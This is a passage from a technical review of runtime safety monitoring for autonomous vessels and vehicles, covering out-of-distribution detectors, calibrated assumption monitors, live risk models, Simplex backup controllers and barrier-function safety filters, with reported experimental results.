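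Reconstruction error, the score the Vanderbilt autoencoder uses, was among the worst, correctly classifying only 26 of the 53 anomalies and 18 of the 45 successes. Ho and colleagues compressed the images with a large pretrained network that rebuilds almost any image well, including images of failures, so the error contained little information. An autoencoder is useful as a monitor only if it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a more powerful one can be a worse monitor.

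On average, the best score reached its threshold a few seconds before a human observer could recognize the outcome. But on the real robot, each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the robot sent its images over a network to another computer. That delay is acceptable for inspecting a stationary gauge but too long for a ferry that has to avoid a kayak.

### Predicting a vessel's motion

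A monitor can also look for unusual movement. *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) presents ODDIT, which tries to detect abnormal motion before it occurs. ODDIT uses a digital twin, a model of a particular vessel that receives live data from it. A recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences, takes the vessel's last 60 states and predicts the next 60. Each state includes quantities such as forward speed, rate of turn and roll. There is one state per second, so the prediction reaches a minute ahead. An autoencoder then scores the predicted states.

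ODDIT raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the average training error by more than three standard deviations. Unlike with a conformal threshold, the false alarm rate depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one normal state in 740 exceeds the threshold. For other distributions, as many as one in ten could.

Isaku and colleagues tested ODDIT on five simulated vessels, from the 1.6-metre Remus 100 underwater vehicle to a 175-metre container ship. They disturbed each test voyage for two minutes with noisy position readings, extreme rudder angles or a stronger current. The results below show how many normal states ODDIT would accept if the threshold were low enough to detect 95% of the abnormal ones.

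| Disturbance | Normal states accepted |
|---|---|
| Current rises from 0.5 to 0.65 m/s | 99.7% to 99.99% |
| Noisy position readings, three smaller vessels | 94% to 99% |
| Noisy position readings, 160-metre cargo ship | 83% to 92% |
| Extreme rudder angles during turns, cargo ship normally using 30° | 65% |
| Rudder at 50°, Remus 100 | 65% |

The current was easy to detect because it changed the vessel's sideways speed, roll and heading at the same time. The extreme rudder angles were harder because a large ship that is already turning sharply moves much like one with a steering fault. At 65% accuracy on normal data, a monitor that checks the vessel every second would raise a false alarm for about one normal second in three. Even at 99%, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour, so ODDIT would also need a method such as the cumulative sum.

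Isaku and colleagues compared ODDIT with a simpler check, which measures the difference between the predicted and the actual state. The two performed about equally well for currents, and the simpler check did better for the rudder faults on Remus 100. But the simpler check works only after the actual state is known, so it cannot provide an early warning. It is unclear how early ODDIT warns, because the evaluation measures only how well it separates normal from abnormal states. Because no model can predict a rudder fault from data recorded before the fault, ODDIT can at best detect the first signs and warn of what will follow.

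### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

All these monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, but the people responsible for a vessel want to know when outputs are wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers often confuse the two. Their example is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classifies 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, and still classifies 80.4% correctly when their brightness is doubled.

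Suppose a perfect detector of unfamiliar images receives 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 brightened ones. It rejects all the brightened photographs, although the network would have classified 804 of them correctly. It accepts all the originals, including 63 that the network gets wrong. The detector correctly separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but most of its rejections are unnecessary and it misses every error on a familiar image.

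The Vanderbilt tests also produced unnecessary alarms. In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. In the braking test, the p-values fell when the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder could not rebuild, although the sign had nothing to do with the distance to the car ahead.

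Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Many monitors would raise an alarm at a black ceiling, even though it should make no difference to the robot. The researchers warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and lead operators to distrust it. An operator used to false alarms about harmless shells may also dismiss an alarm about a buried pipe.

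Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, can reduce this problem. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a version in which the monitor multiplies the reconstruction error by the saliency map, so that an odd object in an irrelevant corner has little effect. But if the network ignores a kayak, the saliency map may give the kayak little weight, and the monitor will then ignore it too.

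Koutsoukos also reports a test on Boeing's airport images, in which aircraft and ground vehicles were familiar and people were not. The monitor combined an autoencoder with SVDD, and the area under its ROC curve was about 0.85. This means that a randomly chosen image with a person scored higher than a randomly chosen familiar image about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is much weaker than the perfect detection of heavy rain, perhaps because rain alters the whole image and a person alters only a small part of it.

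Errors on familiar inputs are more dangerous because they trigger no alarm. If the training data included both pipelines and rock ridges with similar echoes, the p-value stays high even when the network confuses the two. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an image looks valid and the network answers confidently even though the features it normally relies on are missing. The paper proposes a monitor that checks for those features inside the network and discards the answer if they are absent. For the pipeline vehicle, such a monitor could reject a distance estimate when nothing inside the network corresponds to a pipe.

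Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, recommend combining three kinds of monitor, which they demonstrate on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits before the network runs.
- An out-of-distribution monitor measures the brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges in the image, and rejects values that were extreme in the training data.
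- A model-scope monitor compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections in the training data.

Each monitor covers gaps in the others. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the images, the position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the change. An image with normal brightness and colour can still lead to a wrong detection, which only the model-scope monitor has a chance of catching. Guérin and colleagues found that monitors improve if developers leave out the training images that the network gets wrong, because otherwise the monitor learns to treat those errors as normal.

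The right response also depends on how the input differs from the training data. Hodge and colleagues distinguish a blurred road sign from a type of sign that was not in the training data. On a ferry, slowing down may bring a blurred object within the range of the cameras, but it will not help the network recognize a new kind of craft. Some recent systems use a vision-language model to assess whether unusual scenes are dangerous.

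To compare monitors, Dario and colleagues measure three proportions: wrong outputs the monitor rejects, wrong outputs it lets through, and correct outputs it rejects. All three require labelled test images, which are scarce for sonar. Without them, developers can show that a monitor detects murky water, but they cannot tell how often the network would have found the pipe anyway.

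## Checking during operation whether the safety argument still holds

Engineers can monitor the assumptions behind a vehicle's safety proof as well as checking for unfamiliar images, because an image alarm does not settle whether the vehicle is still safe. A bed of shells can raise an alarm without affecting anything the proof relies on, while a jammed fin can invalidate the proof even though every image looks ordinary.

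### Turning a proof into assumptions to monitor

Ruchkin and colleagues use a grid search to find where their proof for the pipeline vehicle works. They divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes, use simulations to discard boxes that are clearly unsafe, and attempt a proof for each remaining box. The proof then assumes that the vehicle's starting state and model parameters fall within one of the boxes where the attempt succeeded.

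No sensor can check this assumption as a whole, but existing software can monitor it in two parts. *A*₁ covers the vehicle's heading and its distance from the pipe, and *A*₂ covers how the vehicle moves and senses. Under *A*₂, the measured heading may differ from the true one by *d* times the commanded turn, with *d* between −0.1 and 1.5. This difference roughly represents the delay in the heading estimate during a turn.

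Broader assumptions cause fewer needless alarms but make safety harder to prove. The alarms are also of little use unless the vehicle is usually in danger when an assumption fails. In the pipeline tests, the vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of cases where an assumption was false.

### A calibrated confidence for each assumption

For *A*₁, Ruchkin and colleagues use a particle filter. It keeps many guesses of the vehicle's distance and heading, moves each one according to the model, and gives more weight to guesses that match the measurements. If guesses with 85% of the weight lie in the proven region, the confidence is 0.85.

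For *A*₂, a program called ModelGuard searches for parameter values with which the model could have produced the last four observations. If it finds any, the confidence is 1. Otherwise, the confidence depends on how much of the parameter range the program has ruled out.

A monitor is calibrated if its assumption holds in 80% of the cases in which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Raw monitors often fail this test, so Ruchkin and colleagues correct each confidence *m* with a method called Platt scaling:

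*m*′ = 1 / (1 + exp(*a* ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)) + *b*))

With *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, the confidence stays the same. With *a* = −0.5 and *b* still 0, an overconfident 0.99 falls to 0.91. The developers fit *a* and *b* to earlier runs where they know whether the assumption held. They can also penalize overconfidence more heavily than excessive caution, because a missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one.

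### Combining the confidences

The proof needs both assumptions, so the simplest combined confidence is the product *M*₁*M*₂. A weighted average is less suitable. If the confidences are 0.95 and 0.05, the product is about 0.05, but an equally weighted average is 0.5, even though the second assumption is almost certainly false.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on how far the product can overstate the truth. Suppose the product is *x*. Neither confidence can exceed 1, so neither can be lower than *x*. If each monitor is wrong by at most *e*, each assumption holds with a probability of at least *x* − *e*. If the assumptions are also independent, given the combined confidence, both hold with a probability of at least (*x* − *e*)². For *e* = 0.05, this gives:

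| Combined confidence | Guaranteed probability that both assumptions hold |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 |

The guarantee is much weaker than the confidence suggests, especially for mid-range values. However, these are worst cases, and the product is usually closer to the truth.

The proof guarantees safety when both assumptions hold, so a confidence that does not overstate how likely they are to hold does not overstate how likely the vehicle is to be safe. A low confidence is harder to interpret because the vehicle may still be safe for reasons the proof does not cover. The bound on the average error in predicting safety therefore includes two extra terms, one for safe behaviour that the model leaves out and one for safe behaviour that the assumptions exclude.

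### When assumptions or monitors fail together

Suppose each of two assumptions holds with a probability of 0.9. (The figures are invented.)

| Violations | Both assumptions hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Always at the same time | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Never at the same time | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of violation. But the pipeline vehicle needs both assumptions to hold, so a shared cause instead makes the product of 0.81 too low, which leads to false alarms but not to missed ones. The warning does apply to a vehicle that needs only one of two sonars, because a shared cause raises the probability of losing both from 1% to 10%.

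Correlated errors in the monitors are dangerous in either case. Suppose a jammed fin makes both assumptions false, and each monitor's output drops to 0.1 except in one jam out of ten, when it stays at 0.9. If the monitors miss jams independently, the product of their outputs stays at 0.81 in one jam out of 100 and is at most 0.09 in the other 99. If the same faulty heading measurement causes both monitors to miss the same jams, the product stays at 0.81 in one jam out of ten.

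Calibrating the monitors separately cannot reveal this problem, because each one behaves the same in both situations. To detect it, developers need recordings of both monitors from the same runs. The pipeline vehicle faces this risk because both of its monitors rely on the measured range and heading.

### Results for the pipeline vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues ran 194 missions in a detailed simulator. The vehicle approached the pipe at an angle of 5 to 25 degrees, and a fin jammed in about a third of the runs. The monitors made safety predictions throughout the first 20 seconds of each run, for a total of 3,880. The researchers tuned the monitors on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times.

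In the table, the ranking score is the probability that a safe case receives a higher confidence than an unsafe one. The last column shows the largest amount by which confidence exceeded the observed proportion of safe cases in any of ten confidence bands.

| Method | Ranking score | Average calibration error | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
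| Model monitor alone | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Product squared | 0.82 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The product ranked cases only slightly better than the position monitor alone, but it cut the largest overstatement by almost half. Squaring the product removed the overstatement but made the estimates too pessimistic. Penalizing overconfidence four times as heavily had a similar effect on the plain product, whose average error rose from 0.11 to 0.31.

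The last two methods learn from recordings of both monitors together. The Bayesian estimate's high ranking score suggests that these recordings contain useful information that the product does not use. But predictions from the same run resemble each other, so 3,880 predictions from 194 runs are weaker evidence than 3,880 independent predictions would be.

### Assurance cases that change during operation

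A safety proof is usually only one part of an assurance case, and other parts can also depend on conditions during the mission. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for software that changes its own configuration. At design time, engineers verify the controller that makes the changes and write a partial assurance case, with placeholders for evidence that does not exist yet. During the mission, the controller checks a model of each possible new configuration, and the results fill the placeholders.

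Their example is an underwater vehicle that measures a property of the water, such as salinity, with several sensors. The controller can change the vehicle's speed and switch sensors on or off. It has four requirements:

1. Take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres.
2. Use at most 120 joules for the sensors per 10 metres.
3. Among the configurations that meet these limits, choose the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy use and the inverse of speed.
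4. If no suitable configuration is found within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, reduce the speed to zero.

Suppose one sensor takes five measurements a second, 90% of them accurate enough, and uses 4 joules for each. These figures are invented and ignore the effect of speed on accuracy. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle takes 25 measurements per 10 metres, of which 22.5 are accurate on average, and uses 100 joules. If the sensor slows to four measurements a second, the average falls to 18 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The controller can slow the vehicle to 1.6 metres per second, which restores the original figures, or switch on a second sensor and use more energy.

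The new evidence shows that the chosen configuration meets the requirements, but ENTRUST assumes that the requirements are right and that the underlying vehicle works correctly. For example, a vehicle that complies with the fourth requirement by stopping its thrusters in a current may still drift into an obstacle.

### A live probability for one claim

Unlike ENTRUST, which updates an argument, Asaadi and colleagues attach a probability to a claim. Their later paper, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), applies this idea to an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline, and a conventional controller steers. The claim is that the true distance stays below 2 metres.

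The researchers divided the runway's width into nine intervals, seven of them within the 2-metre limit. A dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence each other over time, estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each interval. It uses the camera image, the neural network's estimates, the previous position and an alarm for unfamiliar images. It also predicts the position for the next two seconds, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after passing the limit.

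The claim fails when the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%. Software turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues change the written argument only after the mission, because it exists mainly to convince people.

In one simulated test, the sky was overcast but the neural network had been trained on clear weather. Its own estimates revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was beyond the limit. The Bayesian network detected 99% of them, but it also rejected 20% of the cases within the limit. In three tests of a neural network trained differently, the Bayesian network made no errors at the reported precision.

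However, the threshold can miss complete uncertainty about the aircraft's position. Asaadi and colleagues designed the Bayesian network to spread its probability evenly when the observations differ from its own data. An even spread over nine intervals puts only 22% outside the limit, which is below the threshold, so the aircraft could continue taxiing unless another safeguard stopped it.

Gathering more information can be a better response to such uncertainty. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a drone that must avoid no-fly zones while saving power. If it is uncertain whether its course is safe, the drone can take another photograph or switch on GPS before changing course. An underwater vehicle could similarly surface for a satellite fix, although this takes far longer.

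### Estimating risk from a hazard diagram

A claim about one distance does not show how likely an accident is. To estimate that likelihood, Hartsell and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram, with threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle, and consequences on the right. Barriers along the connecting lines represent safeguards that can stop one event from leading to the next. As conditions change, their program, ReSonAte, recalculates the probability that each barrier will work.

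Suppose an underwater vehicle meets an obstacle once every two minutes. (This example is invented.) The control network avoids 90% of obstacles, and an emergency manoeuvre prevents a collision in 80% of the remaining cases. The collision rate per minute is

*λ* = 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.01

The probability of a collision within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the collision rate per minute, or about 1% for one minute. If a monitor reports unfamiliar sonar images, and earlier simulations show that the control network avoids only half the obstacles in such conditions, *λ* rises to 0.05 and the probability rises to about 5%. When the estimated probability exceeds a set threshold, the assurance case's claim about acceptable risk no longer holds, and the vehicle can surface.

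Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently. If the emergency manoeuvre uses the same sonar as the control network and fails every time the network does, the original rate is 0.05 instead of 0.01. A shared cause makes ReSonAte underestimate the risk unless a monitor detects that cause and the model includes it.

Hartsell and colleagues estimate the probabilities by simulating one threat at a time. If a barrier fails *k* times in *n* trials under some condition, they put its failure probability at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no failures in 300 trials, the estimate is about 0.3%, while the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1%. ReSonAte uses only the single estimate, so its result does not reflect this uncertainty. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how the tool stores such estimates in tables that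 the vehicle consults during operation.

The main test used 608 simulated car journeys with varying weather, camera faults and brightness. Estimated and observed collision rates rose together, although ReSonAte tended to overestimate above one collision a minute. Its changing estimates also fitted the results better than a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, which was a demanding comparison because Hartsell and colleagues had calculated the fixed rate from the same journeys. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds.

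In the underwater example, one thruster lost efficiency after 45 seconds, and the estimated collision probability rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 after the vehicle shifted work to the other thrusters. The estimate moved in the expected direction both times, but Hartsell and colleagues had not yet compared it with how often collisions occurred over many runs.

### Using live risk to control a ship

A ship can also use estimated risk in ordinary decisions, before anything has gone wrong. In *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, Johansen and Utne (2022) build a Bayesian network from an STPA hazard analysis and connect it to the ship's control system. The resulting controller weighs risk against operating cost when choosing which machinery to run, which control mode to use and how fast to sail. For example, a narrow channel in strong wind might justify running a spare engine that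 would waste fuel on the open sea.

*Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues, 2023) adds electronic charts and compares the controller with data from a crewed ship on two coastal routes. Speed and manoeuvring were similar, which suggests that the controller makes reasonable choices in ordinary conditions, but two routes provide little evidence about its estimates of rare accidents. *Online risk modeling for autonomous ships with experimental results* applies a Bayesian network to a ship that holds its position with its thrusters. The decision model intervenes when the estimated probability of a high collision risk passes a threshold. The test scenarios included extreme weather and insufficient power.

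*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) uses risk to choose the route itself. The planner builds a tree of possible paths and uses a Bayesian network to assess risk at sampled points along each one. The network estimates how likely a collision or grounding is and how severe it would be, based on where other vessels will be when the ship arrives at that point. The planner rejects any path on which the risk index exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point.

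To calculate the index, Gezer and colleagues give outcomes a weight of 0, 4, 16, 64 or 256, from negligible to catastrophic, and divide by 256. Suppose a collision has a 5% probability of being catastrophic and a 10% probability of being critical, the next level down. Its index is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.075. If grounding has an index of 0.08 from catastrophic outcomes alone, the combined index is

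1 − (1 − 0.075)(1 − 0.08) = 0.149

The planner accepts this point. If the designers had given critical outcomes a weight of 128 instead of 64, the index would be 0.172 and the planner would reject the point.

In a simulated entry to the harbour of Kristiansund in Norway, one risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds. The planner had 16.7 seconds to produce each new route, enough for about 88,000 calculations. The planner does not yet include the COLREGs, so it may choose a route that passes another ship on the wrong side if the estimated risk there is low.

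### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Gezer and colleagues use the index only to compare one place or action with another, not to measure real accident probabilities. They set the network's weights themselves and did not calibrate it with accident data. The Kristiansund limit of 0.15 therefore does not mean that they would allow almost a 15% chance of a catastrophe at a single point.

That is a reasonable defence for choosing between two routes, because an error that doubles both risks leaves their order unchanged. It does not justify a fixed limit, which depends on the absolute values. An error that affects only one hazard can also change the order. For example, if a network underestimates the risk of grounding, the ship may steer towards shallow water to avoid traffic.

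DNV left probability out of RBAT because software failures are so hard to predict. Live risk models do use probabilities, but developers can estimate these from data only where failures are common enough to count. ReSonAte's car crashed almost once a minute, which is often enough. A ship might collide only once in several decades, so its developers would have to rely on deliberately difficult simulations or expert judgement. Gezer and colleagues suggest collecting that judgement systematically, for example with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

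Better probabilities do not fix a hazard model that omits a hazard. Ruchkin and colleagues argue that monitoring a proof's assumptions avoids the need for a complete list of hazards and failures. This argument is strong for unexpected faults in the vehicle. If a fin jams or a rope wraps around it, the vehicle turns more slowly than the model predicts, and the monitor can detect this without identifying the cause. But their proof concerns only the distance from the pipe. If a fishing net hangs in the vehicle's path 20 metres from the pipe, both assumptions can hold and the confidence can stay high until the vehicle is caught.

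## Switching to a simpler controller before a violation

A monitor can detect that a proof no longer applies or that the collision risk has passed its limit, but the vehicle stays on the same course until something changes its commands. The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s and some aircraft also use, is a standard way to make that change. The main controller, which may be an unverified neural network, steers by default. A decision module predicts where each of the main controller's commands leads, and a backup controller, which is simpler and easier to verify, takes over while it can still keep the vehicle safe.

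*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares a vehicle with a main and a backup controller to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The pupil may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene. The safety argument depends on the decision module and the backup controller, so developers could retrain the main controller without proving again that the vehicle is safe.

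The decision module should switch to the backup as late as it safely can, because the main controller is there to do the job better or faster. A module that always chose the backup would be safe, but it would defeat the purpose of having a main controller.

### The latest moment to switch

Suppose a vessel approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, and its backup controller can only brake. The calculation is the same as for the ferry and the kayak, except that the obstacle does not move. With a delay of *t* seconds and a deceleration of *a*, the backup must take over at a distance of at least

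*D* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 5 metres per second, with a deceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, the vessel needs 50 seconds and 125 metres to stop. A delay of 2 seconds before braking adds 10 metres, and a delay of 10 seconds adds 50. At half the speed, the braking distance falls to 31 metres.

The delay includes the time to detect the obstacle, compute the decision and reverse the thrusters. It also includes the interval between checks, because a module that checks once every two seconds has to switch now if the next check would come too late.

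A backup that can turn may need much less room. *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat* (Trende and Ögren, 2026) assumes a speed of 5 metres per second and a turning radius of 10 metres for the hydrofoil boat Evolo. If the boat heads straight for a quay, it needs 10 metres to turn parallel to it, plus 1 metre for its own size. Few ships can turn this tightly, and turning also requires open water to one side.

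### Predicting the result of a command on board

The formula is enough for a vessel moving in a straight line towards one obstacle. For a vehicle that steers among several, the decision module can compute a reachable set. Musau and colleagues at Vanderbilt University did this on a race car one-tenth the size of a real one. Their program carries out these steps 20 times a second:

1. Take the main controller's latest command and assume that it stays the same for the next second.
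2. Apply it to a simple model of the car to compute a chain of boxes that contains every position the car could reach.
3. Compute similar boxes for the other cars, assuming that they keep their speed and direction.
4. Switch to the backup if the car's boxes overlap a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes. Otherwise, let the command through.

The program uses only the main controller's command, not how the controller produced it, so a network with billions of parameters is no harder to check than a small one. In the design-time proofs, larger networks are harder to check.

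Each check can take at most 25 milliseconds. The program starts with a coarse calculation and repeats it, halving the time step each time, which makes the boxes tighter and reduces false alarms. Each repetition takes about twice as long as the one before, so the program stops when the next would exceed the limit.

Musau and colleagues chose a horizon of one second because the car, at speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, can stop in about that time. The vessel in the example above needs 50 seconds to stop, and at constant speed it would travel 250 metres in that time. The same rule would therefore switch to the backup twice as far from the obstacle as braking requires. A more efficient rule would predict the vessel's motion under the main controller only until the next check, and under the backup's braking after that. Even then, the prediction has to cover almost a minute, during which the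 wind can change and other ships can turn.

### Results on the race car

Karsai and colleagues measured computing time on the car's small onboard computer in 20 runs with each of two learned controllers, one that steered directly from camera images and one trained by reinforcement learning. The check added about 7 to 20 milliseconds on average, during which a car moving at 1 metre per second travels at most 2 centimetres. In a demonstration, the image-based controller caused collisions without the check and none with it. The backup controller drove at 0.7 metres per second and steered towards gaps between obstacles.

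Musau and colleagues later tested three main controllers in a simulator. They used 12 combinations of speed, traffic and obstacles, with five one-minute runs of each, so every figure in the table is out of 60 runs.

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 | 0 |
| Neural network steering from images | 41 | 12 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 | 10 |

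Musau and colleagues did not verify the backup, a slower version of the gap-following controller, so collisions remained possible. This does not explain why collisions increased in the last row. All ten of those collisions occurred in the races with fewer cars, when the main controller's speed was set to 0.5 metres per second. The decision module judged more than 80% of the commands in these races unsafe, so the backup drove most of the time. Its top speed was 0.3 metres per second while the opponents drove at 0.5, so the slow car may have been in their way.

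A much longer horizon eliminated the collisions in later simulations, but the backup then drove far more of the time.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

With Simplex, the main controller has full control until the last moment and then none. A safety filter instead changes each command as little as possible. One type uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

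d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. (More general versions replace *αh* with another increasing function of *h*.) When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. When *h* reaches zero, it may not fall any further, so the vehicle never enters an unsafe state. Among the allowed commands that the engine and rudder can carry out, the filter picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the main controller's command.

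For the braking vessel, let *s* be the distance to the obstacle and *h* the part of that distance not needed for braking:

*h* = *s* − *v*²/(2*a*)

If the vessel accelerates at a rate *u*, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*, and the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

At 5 metres per second and with *α* = 0.1 per second, this gives:

| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
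|---|---|---|
| 225 m | 100 m | 0.10 m/s² |
| 175 m | 50 m | 0 |
| 150 m | 25 m | −0.05 m/s² |
| 125 m | 0 | −0.10 m/s² |

If the main controller keeps commanding more speed, the filter first stops the vessel from accelerating and then brakes harder as the distance shrinks. In the last row, it commands exactly the vessel's maximum deceleration. An allowed command always exists if *h* was not negative at the start.

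Not every choice of *h* has this property. Kim (2026) warns in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that developers often choose a plausible function and claim that it guarantees safety without checking the vehicle's physical limits. Kim's extreme example is a vehicle that touches a wall while moving towards it at the speed of light. If *h* is the distance to the wall, the vehicle counts as safe because *h* is zero, but no brakes could stop it in time.

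The same mistake can occur at ordinary speeds. If *h* is the plain distance *s*, the inequality limits the speed to *αs*. With *α* = 0.1, the vessel starts to slow down only 50 metres from the obstacle and would have to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, five times its maximum deceleration. With *α* = 0.02, the vessel can brake hard enough, but it has to start 250 metres away. Kim describes this trade-off for barrier functions in general and adds that many successful demonstrations use robots that can stop almost at once. Those demonstrations are weak evidence that the method would work on a ship, which takes much longer to stop.

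### Barrier functions on boats

Trende and Ögren assume that Evolo travels at a fixed speed, because a hydrofoil is efficient only in a narrow speed range. Their barrier function therefore measures the room left to turn rather than to brake. It replaces the obstacle with a straight line touching the obstacle's edge and treats everything beyond the line as forbidden. A line at right angles to the shortest path to the obstacle often blocks more water than necessary, so the filter compares 12 lines at different angles and uses the one that changes the steering command least.

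The simulations covered 500 encounters for each of four methods, with a slower boat on a trip that takes 75 seconds without obstacles. The new filter delayed the boat by 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 10.3 seconds for a filter that used only the right-angled line and more than 33 seconds for two established methods. The proof of safety covers only obstacles slower than the boat, because a faster obstacle could catch the boat whatever the boat did.

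The shorter delay came with a much smaller gap, averaging 0.1 metres at the closest point, against 2 metres with the right-angled line. At sea, Evolo happened to stay farther from the obstacle than in the simulations, probably because it did not respond to steering commands exactly as the model predicted. Trende and Ögren argue that engineers can add a suitable margin more easily to a filter with a small, predictable gap than to one that is already cautious by an unknown amount. This is convincing if the engineers have measured the model error, which Trende and Ögren do not attempt.

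Other crews are harder to predict than a boat's own steering. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues at MIT, 2026) presents a filter designed for the worst possible move by every other vessel. The filter computes how fast that move could reduce *h* and requires its own vessel to compensate. It needs the other vessel's position, top speed and maximum rate of turn, but not its intentions. The group tested the filter on three different uncrewed vessels and a boat with a human driver. It gave the best results for safety and efficiency when combined with software that follows the COLREGs.

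The MIT model leaves out inertia because the filter has no information about how other vessels accelerate. In the model, thrust changes the vessel's speed immediately. This may be accurate enough for small, agile craft, but the vessel that needs 125 metres to stop would require a different barrier function.

A minimum distance also does not determine which side to pass on. Thyri (2022), in a doctoral thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, places a zone around every other ship and shapes it according to the type of encounter. A ferry that stays outside the zone also complies with the COLREGs rules for overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters. Thyri tested some of the algorithms on a full-scale electric passenger ferry that tracked other vessels with radar and lidar. The algorithms ran in real time and tolerated realistic tracking errors. *Efficient COLREGs-Compliant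 Collision Avoidance using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Function* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2025) also builds the collision rules into a barrier function, with an emphasis on computational efficiency. Trende and Ögren have left the COLREGs for future work.

### Keeping an escape plan ready

A good barrier function is hard to find for a ship among dozens of islands. A predictive safety filter instead searches for an escape plan every time the main controller issues a command. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, tested one on a simulated 1:70 model of a supply ship, which a reinforcement-learning network steered. The filter plans 50 commands, *u*₀ to *u*₄₉, for the next 25 seconds by solving this problem:

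minimize ‖*u*₀ − *u*‖²

subject to *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ), every *x*ᵢ in *X*, and *x*₅₀ in *X*_f

Here *u* is the network's command, *f* is the model of the ship, and *X* is the set of states at a safe distance from all obstacles. The terminal safe set *X*_f contains states from which a simple controller can keep the ship safe indefinitely. The ship carries out only *u*₀, and the filter then makes a new plan. If no new plan works, the rest of the old one still leads to the terminal safe set, as long as the model and the predicted movements of other ships are correct.

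The filter treats a change in thrust as 100 times as costly as a comparable change in turning force, so it usually steers around obstacles instead of slowing down. It took less than 10 milliseconds on average to find a plan. Vaaler and colleagues ran 100 random scenarios at each of three levels of difficulty:

| Scenario | Collision-free without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles | 98% | 100% |
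| Fixed and moving obstacles | 96% | 100% |
| The same, with currents and other disturbances | 95% | 100% |

They then tested the filter using maps of three areas in and around the Trondheim fjord and recordings of ship traffic. In the fjord crossing, the filter reduced collisions from 17 in 100 runs to none. Across all three areas, three collisions occurred in 300 runs with the filter. In one of them, another ship turned towards the vessel after the filter had assumed the ship would continue straight ahead. The recorded ships could not react to the vessel, which made the test harder than real traffic in this respect.

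The filter had an advantage in this comparison because it received the positions and velocities of other ships, while the network had only lidar measurements. When the filter also had only lidar, it no longer prevented every collision with moving obstacles during training.

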